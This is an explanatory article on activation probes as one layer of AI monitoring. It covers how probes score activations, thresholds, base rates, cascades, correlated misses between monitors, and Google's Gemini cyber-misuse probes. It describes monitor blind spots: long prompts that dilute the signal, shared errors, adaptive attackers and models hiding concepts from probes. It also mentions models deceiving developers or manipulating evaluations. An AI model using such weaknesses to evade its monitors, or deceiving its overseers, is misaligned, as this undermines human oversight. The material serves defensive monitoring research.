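# Activation probes as one layer of monitoring for AI misuse and misalignment

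## What an activation probe is and where it sits in a monitoring system

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a neural network and estimates whether what the network is processing has some property. In AI safety, the network is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, and the property is a sign of danger, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or a model deceiving the people it works for. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the simplest version, the linear probe, in 2016. As of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all run probes in the systems that monitor their models, usually as a first screen that takes less compute than the slower, more accurate check that follows.

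### From activations to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer outputs thousands of numbers for each token. These numbers are the activations, and together they form a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The activations for a token depend on both the token and the text before it, so the word "charge" produces different activations in a question about phone batteries than in one about explosives.

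Many concepts correspond at least roughly to directions in this space. Scott Alexander's blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with an imaginary network of three neurons. Researchers feed it text about cats in various contexts, average the activations and get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate "cat direction". When later activations point the same way, the text probably has to do with cats.

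A probe learns its direction from two contrasting sets of examples. The developer collects texts and labels each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless), runs them all through the model, and saves the activation vector h at a chosen layer. Training then adjusts a vector of weights w, with one weight for each number in h, and a constant b, until the score

sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

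comes out close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The term w·h means "multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results", and the sigmoid squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that training on the three-neuron network gives w = [4, 0, 2] and b = −2. The activations [0.8, 0, 0.35] then produce a total of 1.9 and a score of 0.87, while [0.1, 0.9, 0.2] produce −1.2 and a score of 0.23. The quantity that training minimises, binary cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The language model itself does not change at any point.

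Researchers choose which layer to probe by trial and error. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tried several and settled on layer 31 of an 80-layer model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) also used one layer from the middle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) concatenated the activations of all layers into one vector and found that this worked better than using fewer layers.

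The formula scores each token, so the developer has to combine the scores to judge a whole prompt or conversation. Taking the mean fails when the harmful part is short, since thirty harmful tokens in a document of three thousand make up only 1% of the average. Taking the maximum avoids that problem but lets a single odd token trigger the alarm. Most practical designs fall between the two. Some average over a short sliding window and then take the highest average. Others, known as attention probes, learn from the training data how much weight to give each token. Cunningham and colleagues trained with a window of 16 tokens, which reduces an isolated spike of 8 (measured before the sigmoid, with neighbours at zero) to 0.5. In use, they replaced the window with a running average that updates with each new score, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

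Finally, the system compares the combined score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the system takes some action; otherwise the exchange goes ahead. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of exchanges with that score are harmful, even though it looks like a probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their own probes were imperfectly calibrated in this sense. Imperfect calibration is one reason developers choose thresholds by testing instead of setting them at 0.5.

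### Why the reading costs almost nothing

A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes to produce its reply, so the only extra work is one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every interaction with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. A probe on the prompt also adds almost no delay, since its score is ready before the model produces its first token.

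Only someone who runs the model can get these savings. A business that buys access to a model over the internet usually receives only text, so it has to rely on an output monitor, which reads text (prompts, written reasoning, tool calls or replies) and not activations. A probe is also specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. It may still work after the model is updated, but the developer has to check. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a base model ranked harmful and harmless prompts about as well on two of its successors.

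### What the alarm is for

Misuse monitoring is meant to detect users who want a model's help with something harmful, such as a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Misalignment monitoring is meant to detect a model that acts against what its developer or user intends. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI monitors for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. The same tools serve both purposes, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers.

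The evidence behind a probe for misuse is quite different from the evidence behind one for misalignment. A would-be misuser is a person outside the system who can reword a request many times but typically sees only the replies. Developers can hire people to imitate such users and collect thousands of realistic examples. A misalignment probe reads the activations of the same model that is under suspicion. Genuine examples of a model plotting against its developer are scarce, so researchers mostly train on staged ones and hope that the model represents staged and real plotting the same way internally. Alexander also worries that a model trained to avoid setting off a probe may keep the concept but represent it differently.

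When a probe's score crosses the threshold, the system can block the exchange in real time or flag it for later review. With blocking, false alarms interrupt innocent users. This can be especially disruptive where text appears on the user's screen as the model writes it, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. Flagging doesn't disturb innocent users, but reviewers have to deal with the false alarms, and a harmful answer may go out before anyone looks. McKenzie and colleagues judged their probes too error-prone to act alone where false alarms affect users directly, but promising as a filter that triggers further analysis. When the model is working as an agent, blocking means halting its job, and Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's research systems can take up to 35 seconds to do so after receiving the order.

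A common compromise is a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes only some cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system clears any case that scores below the lower threshold, treats any case above the upper one as an attack, and sends those in between to a language model. This design can tolerate a probe that refers too many harmless cases, since an unnecessary referral only uses some extra computing time. But even a very good language model can't catch a harmful case that the probe has scored below the lower threshold, because the system never sends it that case.

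### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Five quantities describe how well a monitor does:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags. The rest are misses.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful. It belongs to the traffic and not to the monitor.
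- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up performance over all possible thresholds.

Imagine a test set of 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful (a base rate of 10%). One and the same probe might give these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged (of 100) | Harmless cases flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
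| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 45 | 9 | 45% | 1% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 90 | 75% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 360 | 95% | 40% | 21% |

Every row uses the same probe with a different threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the misses from 55 to 5 but raises the false alarms from 9 to 360. A company that blocks replies would probably want the top row, while one that passes alarms to a second monitor might prefer the bottom one. Precision also depends on the base rate. In real traffic, far fewer than one in ten requests are harmful, so precision can be much lower than any figure in the table.

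AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Joining the points from the table's three rows with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.90, but at a false-positive rate of 1% this probe misses more than half of the harmful cases. The more useful papers therefore also report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

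All of these figures except the base rate depend on both the probe and the test data, so they can change when the data change. A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of training examples, which may be harmful intent or just the vocabulary that happens to accompany it. On prompts from an independent source, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer* flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a developer used to train or test a monitor and the data the monitor processes in use.

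Researchers disagree about whether activations give a monitor information that the text does not. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and, more importantly, that the two made unrelated errors. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), however, probes only matched a text classifier trained on the same examples, and at the same false-positive rate they detected harm no better than the monitored model's own refusals. Refusals are a demanding but fair baseline, because an attempt at misuse has already failed if the model refuses. A probe is therefore useful when it catches harmful prompts that the model would have answered. Even a probe with mediocre overall recall could do this if it misses different cases from the other safeguards.

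### The other layers, and the argument they are meant to support

Developers use probes alongside other safeguards. The first defence against misuse is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but Kramár and colleagues describe current methods as not robust enough to suffice. Output monitors, usually language models instructed to look for problems, read the text going in and out. Human reviewers examine the most worrying cases flagged by the automatic checks. The company can then restrict or close the account, and it can limit in advance who gets access to the riskiest capabilities. Defences against misalignment are layered in a similar way, though there may be no user to ban. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes beneath a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response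 team. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what a misbehaving model can reach.

When a monitoring system has so many layers, someone has to explain why they are good enough together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case sets out what "safe enough" means, why the system meets that standard, what evidence supports the reasoning, and under which conditions the conclusion holds.

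The practice of writing safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and AI developers are only starting to adopt it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an aspirational "north star". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the safety cases proposed for AI so far rely too heavily on tests of a finished model. They note that in aviation, the case for an engine's safety rests on decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of it.

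In a safety case, a probe would support a premise such as "if a user or the model attempts this, the monitors will very probably catch it in time". Recall on a test set is evidence for that premise only to the extent that the test resembles real use. Real traffic may differ from the test data, and an adaptive attacker, who designs attempts using knowledge of the monitor, will look for cases that the test left out. A failed attack by a hired team is some evidence, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Safety cases at AISI* that one then needs reasons to believe the team was capable and well motivated. Two monitors may also miss the same cases more often than chance would produce (a correlated failure), so that the second adds less than its own test results suggest. A threshold low enough to catch nearly everything may also produce more false alarms than reviewers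 can handle. How much a safety case can rely on a probe depends on how large each of these problems is in practice.

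## A probe for high-stakes conversations, and the arithmetic of two layers

At NeurIPS 2025, McKenzie and colleagues presented a probe that detects "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could have substantial real-world consequences. A patient's question about a drug dose can be high-stakes without anyone meaning harm, so a flag from this probe is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of misuse. The researchers also had misalignment in mind, because models seem to deceive more under pressure, but their own check of that link was inconclusive. Higher stakes went with more deception in some datasets of deceptive model behaviour, with less in one, and had no clear relation to it in others. Kramár and colleagues cite the work among the precedents for Google's own probes.

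### Training on invented conversations

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. It invented situations in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject and kind of people. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, while another teacher's class is losing interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, in the same anxious tone and at about the same length, so that neither tone nor length would reveal which situation was high-stakes. Across the whole set, the messages varied in tone, length and style and were in English, French, German and Hindi.

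The team then had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating, and discarded messages with a middling rating (4 to 7) or low confidence. They also trained a classifier that only counted words and used it to find and remove examples dominated by giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial". The finished probe could still be misled by a single word. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

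McKenzie and colleagues took 6,461 test examples from six existing collections. Five contain text from real people: requests for harmful help, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and attempts in several languages to draw harmful answers out of a model. The sixth contains synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o labelled these examples too, and the team again dropped the ambiguous cases and balanced each collection so that half its examples were high-stakes.

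The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Of the six designs, the three that used every token did best: the plain mean, a "softmax" version that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and the attention probe. The attention probe has two learned vectors, q and v. For a token with activations h, v·h measures how high-stakes the token looks and q·h determines how much it counts in the average. Designs that depended on the last token or on a single peak in the scores did worse, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context.

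The attention probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic examples not used in training and averaged 0.916 on the six test collections. The baselines were language models that read the text and were either instructed to judge the stakes ("prompted") or trained further on the same synthetic examples ("fine-tuned"). Llama-3.3-70B itself reached 0.929 when prompted, and the probe performed about as well as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many.

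When the false-positive rate is limited to 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe catches 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor catches 55%. The probe catches far more at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, which the researchers consider reasonable for a first filter.

In an online summary of the paper, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that giving the probe 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than any language-model monitor they tried. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the team did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples. The improvement still suggests that much of the gap between 0.99 and 0.916 came from distribution shift. Some of the errors would be hard for any monitor to avoid. A request for a stock price is routine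 in most settings but high-stakes when an agent is supplying live data to a trading firm, and the conversation may not reveal the setting.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a second monitor

The cascade in the paper works in four steps:

1. The probe scores every conversation.
2. The system ranks the scores and selects the k% closest to the median, where the probe is least certain.
3. A language model scores the selected conversations.
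4. The final score for those conversations is the average of the two scores. All others keep the probe's score.

Raising k takes more compute and generally improves the result. Running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on every case did no better than a cascade that used it on only 40% of them. With the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade did not beat the monitor alone but came close with a fraction of the compute.

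More surprisingly, the cascade also improved when the second monitor was a small fine-tuned model, Gemma-3-1B, that was worse at the task than the probe. Averaging can do this if the two monitors make different mistakes. Suppose the probe's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the second monitor's has one with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, the error of the average has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²)/2, or about 0.90, which is better than the probe alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 1.09, which is worse than the probe alone. So the gain from Gemma is indirect evidence that its errors differed from the probe's. A second monitor can also be too weak to help. When the same Gemma model was prompted instead of fine-tuned, the cascade did much worse than the probe alone.

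McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend routing cases around the median in a deployed system, where a high-stakes flag would lead to further processing rather than serve as the final verdict. Routing around the median also works poorly when harmful conversations are rare. Half of the cases in their test data are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in ten thousand is harmful, the median conversation is ordinary, and nearly everything a language model reads around it will be harmless.

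### When one conversation in ten thousand is harmful

Suppose a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate monitors 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. These rates, like those for the second monitor below, are illustrative. The probe flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged conversations are harmful.

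In general, for recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When harm is rare, π is tiny and 1 − π is close to 1, so false alarms far outnumber real ones unless f is tiny as well. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would hardly help here, because it would add only ten real alarms to the existing ten thousand alarms.

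On a balanced test, where half of all conversations are harmful, the same probe's precision would be 99%. It would be 89% at a base rate of 8%, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses as a realistic figure in a benchmark for language-model monitors, and 48% at 1%. (Even at 8%, *PreAct-Bench* found that none of the models it tested combined few misses with high precision well enough to be considered reliable in deployment.) Precision depends on the base rate, but AUROC does not, because it compares harmful cases with harmless ones regardless of how many there are of each. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) highlights this difference between the two kinds of measure. A developer who reports only an AUROC of 0.916 has therefore not told the people handling the alarms how many to expect.

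For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless test cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of 0.009% would therefore take more than 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. The largest test collection that McKenzie and colleagues used has about 1,500 low-stakes cases, which is enough to estimate recall at a 1% false-positive rate but not at a rate a hundred times lower. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, accounts for this uncertainty by calculating precision from the pessimistic end of each estimate, at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Otherwise, a detector that raised no false alarms in a small test would appear to have 100% precision at any base rate.

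### Layers in series and in parallel

The second layer is a reviewer, which could be a language model that reads the text of each flagged conversation. If it has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, it confirms about 86 of the 90 harmful conversations and wrongly confirms about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision rises from under 1% to 46%. At five minutes per case, a person would need about 15 hours to examine the remaining conversations, compared with about 840 hours without the reviewer.

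This arrangement is in series, meaning that the reviewer reads only what the probe has flagged and both must agree to raise an alarm. In a parallel arrangement, both monitors read everything and either can raise the alarm. Medicine combines diagnostic tests in the same two ways, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls the AND rule and the OR rule.

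With independent errors, the example works out as follows:

| Arrangement | Conversations the reviewer reads | Harmful cases flagged (of 100) | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Reviewer alone | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Series | 10,089 | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| Parallel | 1,000,000 | 99.5 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

The series arrangement catches fewer harmful cases than either monitor would alone. Of the 14.5 cases it misses, the probe misses 10 and the reviewer misses the other 4.5, so even a perfect reviewer would recover less than a third of them. The parallel arrangement misses almost nothing, but it roughly doubles the false alarms and loses the compute savings that made the probe attractive.

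A developer with a series arrangement can bring its recall closer to that of the parallel one by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe's recall is 98% at a false-positive rate of 10%, the system catches about 93 harmful conversations instead of 86. But the reviewer has to read about 100,000 conversations, and about 1,000 false alarms remain after its review, which lowers precision to 8.5%. At the false-positive rates of 20% to 40% that McKenzie and colleagues have in mind, the reviewer would read at least a fifth of all traffic, and the reviewer accounts for most of a cascade's cost.

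The cascade that McKenzie and colleagues tested is partly parallel. When the probe's score falls in the uncertain middle range, the system averages it with the reviewer's score, so a high score from the reviewer can outweigh an uncertain one from the probe. Otherwise, the system uses the probe's score alone.

### When both monitors miss the same case

These figures assume that the two monitors err independently. If the probe misses a fraction a of harmful cases and the reviewer misses a fraction b, independence means that both miss a fraction ab. Here a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, so both miss 0.5% of harmful cases. Monitors that tend to miss the same cases will do worse, and the correlation coefficient ρ measures by how much.

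To calculate ρ, give each harmful case a 1 if the probe misses it and a 0 if not, and do the same for the reviewer. The covariance of these two variables is P(both miss) − ab. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)), gives ρ. Rearranged, this becomes

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

For the example, the square root is about 0.065. At ρ = 0.5 the second term is about 0.033, and both monitors miss about 3.8% of harmful cases, more than seven times as many as under independence. With these miss rates, ρ can be at most about 0.69, because the share of harmful cases that both monitors miss cannot exceed the 5% that the better one misses. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the same limit for pairs of medical tests. At that maximum, the probe misses every case that the reviewer misses, so running it in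 parallel adds no recall.

A reviewer independent of the probe would catch 95% of the harmful cases that the probe misses. At ρ = 0.5, the reviewer catches only 62% of them, though its recall over all harmful cases is still 95%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine. When two tests depend on each other in this way, the second is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first.

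The assumption of independence matters more with more layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety measures that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is still one in ten, so nine of the measures add no protection.

In a series arrangement, shared misses have the opposite effect. Because an alarm needs both monitors, the system catches slightly more harmful cases when the reviewer and the probe tend to miss the same ones, about 89 instead of 86 at ρ = 0.5. Shared false alarms are the greater danger. Applying the same formula with both false-alarm rates set to 1%, the reviewer confirms about half of the probe's false alarms at ρ = 0.5, roughly 5,000 instead of 100, and precision falls from 46% to under 2%. Even at ρ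 = 0.1, nearly 1,100 false alarms remain and precision is only about 7%. The large gain in precision from adding a reviewer therefore depends almost entirely on the reviewer not flagging the same harmless conversations as the probe.

A small example from Fanshawe and colleagues shows how misleading the assumption of independence can be. Patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of ten cancers. If the second had been equally good and independent, the two together should have found 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so repeating it found no more cancers and added 48 false alarms among 1,299 healthy patients. Ten cancers are too few to establish the size of the correlation, and running the same test twice is an extreme case. But a developer who multiplies the miss rates of two monitors is also assuming that their misses are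 independent.

### What makes monitors fail together

One cause is that GPT-4o labelled the training examples for both the probe and the fine-tuned language models. If it consistently underrated the stakes of some kind of message, both monitors would have learned to do the same. A test is unlikely to reveal this if GPT-4o also labelled the test data, because the shared mistake then counts as a correct answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same distortion when one language model grades another. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they shared the mistake.

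McKenzie and colleagues checked the labels by hand. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of a sample and with one another on only 78%, which suggests that GPT-4o's labels were at least as consistent as a person's. Agreement was lower for the multilingual collection of attempts to draw out harmful answers, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% between reviewers. On that collection, the probe outperformed every language-model monitor except prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations it reads. The researchers suspect that judgements about such unclear cases vary from one language model to another. If so, a probe and a language-model monitor built on the same model will tend to classify these cases the same way and may make the same errors.

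Shared training data and design are a second cause. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between accurate models of different origin. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, after correcting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although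 for nearly every question at least one of the 15 gave the right answer.

These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula, because they measure how often two models make the same mistake once both have failed, while ρ depends on how often both fail. They also don't include probes. But they do make it risky to assume that a reviewer from another company will be independent. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested this more directly with 24 language models that scored code for deliberate sabotage. Pairing models of different origin did not measurably improve detection compared with pairing models of the same origin. Competent monitors' scores on the sabotaged samples had a correlation of 0.58, compared with about 0.18 for weak monitors. Much of that agreement is harmless, since good monitors agree partly because they are both right. Weak monitors make scattered mistakes,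 which averaging removes. This may be why a weak second monitor could help in the cascade of McKenzie and colleagues, while the strongest one gained nothing from being combined with the probe.

The remaining cause is that some conversations are hard to judge, so even monitors that share no labels or training will tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that 10 of the 100 harmful conversations are hard. The probe misses 82% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest, while the reviewer misses 41% and 1%. Overall, the probe misses 10% and the reviewer 5%, as before. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 3.4% of all harmful conversations will get past both, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.44.

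A probe paired with a text monitor might do better than two text monitors, since the probe reads activations instead of text. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* states that two diagnostic tests can be assumed independent only when they rest on different biology, such as a visual examination of tissue and a genetic test. A probe and a text monitor only partly meet that standard. They use different signals, but both come from the same words, and if the monitored model has misunderstood those words, its activations will reflect the misunderstanding.

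A developer can measure how often the two monitors fail together by running both on the same labelled cases and counting the joint misses. The ordinary records of a series cascade are not enough for this, because the reviewer never reads what the probe has cleared. The developer would also have to audit a random sample of unflagged traffic. By the same 3/n rule as before, it would take about 600 harmful cases without one joint miss to support a claim that no more than 0.5% of harmful cases get past both monitors. Even then, an adaptive attacker who finds inputs that defeat both monitors can make joint misses far more common.

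## Google's probes for cyber misuse of Gemini

The probe for high-stakes conversations was a research prototype. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes they had developed for a commercial product, Gemini. These probes are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. They read the activations of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, while it processes the prompt, and do not monitor its replies.

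Cyber misuse is hard for any monitor to detect because harmful and harmless requests are so similar. An attacker and the engineer who maintains a program may both ask a model to find the program's security flaws. Both requests also resemble everyday coding questions, which are even more common. A probe that flagged many of those questions would be useless to Google, no matter how many attacks it caught.

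### The test data and the error measure

The training set is small and contains no long examples. It has 1,928 short prompts on cyberattacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn conversations. Security experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts.

The test data cover nine kinds of input, four harmless and five harmful. The harmless ones are ordinary short prompts, legitimate security questions (such as how a famous data breach happened), conversations about security that never turn malicious, and very long coding prompts. The harmful ones are short attack prompts, long prompts that contain an attack request, conversations that start innocently and become malicious, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and attack prompts that another model generated through automated red-teaming. The long prompts, which the team made by surrounding a short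 request with openly licensed code, average more than 900,000 tokens, close to the most that Gemini accepts.

The team also deliberately tested the probes under distribution shift. The ordinary prompts used for training came from one Google product, and those used for testing came from another. The team set the thresholds on ordinary prompts unrelated to code, then tested on ordinary prompts that were all about code.

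To compare designs on a single number, Kramár and colleagues take a weighted average of the error rates e on the different datasets:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts have the highest weight because nearly all real traffic is harmless. For each probe, the team chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set that contained only short prompts.

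The weights greatly affect the error rates. In an earlier round, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the design that the team eventually selected missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of the red-team prompts. With a weight of 5, it missed 9% and 42%, while its false alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because they found the earlier miss rates too high. That decision is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment that can't be settled by testing, about how much inconvenience to ordinary users is acceptable for each attack caught.

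The weighted totals also need some caution, and the individual error rates are a better guide. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier too, and applying the weights to its nine published error rates gives about 3.1%, while the reported total is 2.04%.

### Why probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones

A short harmful request barely changes an average over 900,000 tokens, and the mean probe in Google's test missed 99% of the long attacks.

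An attention probe should do better, because it learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter. But its weights come from a softmax, so they sum to 1 across the prompt. A token with attention score s gets the weight exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over every token in the prompt, which means each additional token slightly reduces the weight of the others.

Suppose the probe has learned to give harmful tokens an attention score 5 higher than ordinary ones. Each harmful token then has the weight of e⁵, or about 148, ordinary tokens. Thirty harmful tokens receive 90% of the total weight in a prompt of 500 tokens, but only 0.5% in a prompt of 900,000. If harmful tokens have a value of 8 and ordinary ones a value of −2, the probe's output falls from about 7 in the short prompt to about −1.95 in the long one, and the probe classifies the attack as harmless. Keeping 90% of the weight on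 the harmful tokens in the long prompt would require a gap in attention scores of about 12.5. Training on short prompts wouldn't widen the gap that far, because a gap of 5 already gives the right answer on them.

The attention probe in the test missed 88% of long attacks, compared with 10% of short ones. (One passage of the paper describes the problem as too many alarms on long inputs. The measurements show the reverse, with no false alarms at all on 812 long harmless prompts.)

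An attention probe with long prompts in its training data missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The team therefore looked for a probe design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

### How MultiMax combines the scores

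In the team's designs, a small neural network first converts each token's activations into a shorter vector y. The probe then has several "heads", each with its own learned vector v, which can pick up different signs of an attack. An attention head returns a weighted average of v·y over all tokens. A MultiMax head returns only the highest value, and the probe adds up the heads:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ), where h runs over the heads and j over the tokens.

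In the example above, a MultiMax head returns 8 for both the short and the long prompt, because adding ordinary tokens can't lower a maximum. *Speculative Probing* (2026), which uses MultiMax as a baseline for other tasks, likewise explains that one salient token can trigger a head regardless of how much irrelevant text surrounds it.

Irrelevant text can trigger a head too, and a longer prompt contains more of it. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless prompt of 500 tokens then has a 0.05% chance of setting off a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The real figures vary with the probe's design but follow this pattern. A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks, but its false-positive rate was 7.8% on long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% on short ones. A version with 20 heads, which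 gave harmless text more chances to trigger one, flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The team selected a compromise design for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages.

The team also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and reached a variant of MultiMax early on. The final design takes both the highest and the lowest value for each head. The search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so it did not have to generalise from short prompts alone.

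### Error rates by design and type of input

The first two columns of figures show false alarms, and the other five show missed attacks. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. It is given the text of the user's prompt and instructed to judge whether the prompt is an attack.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Misses, multi-turn attacks | Misses, known jailbreaks | Misses, red-team prompts |
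| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
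| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
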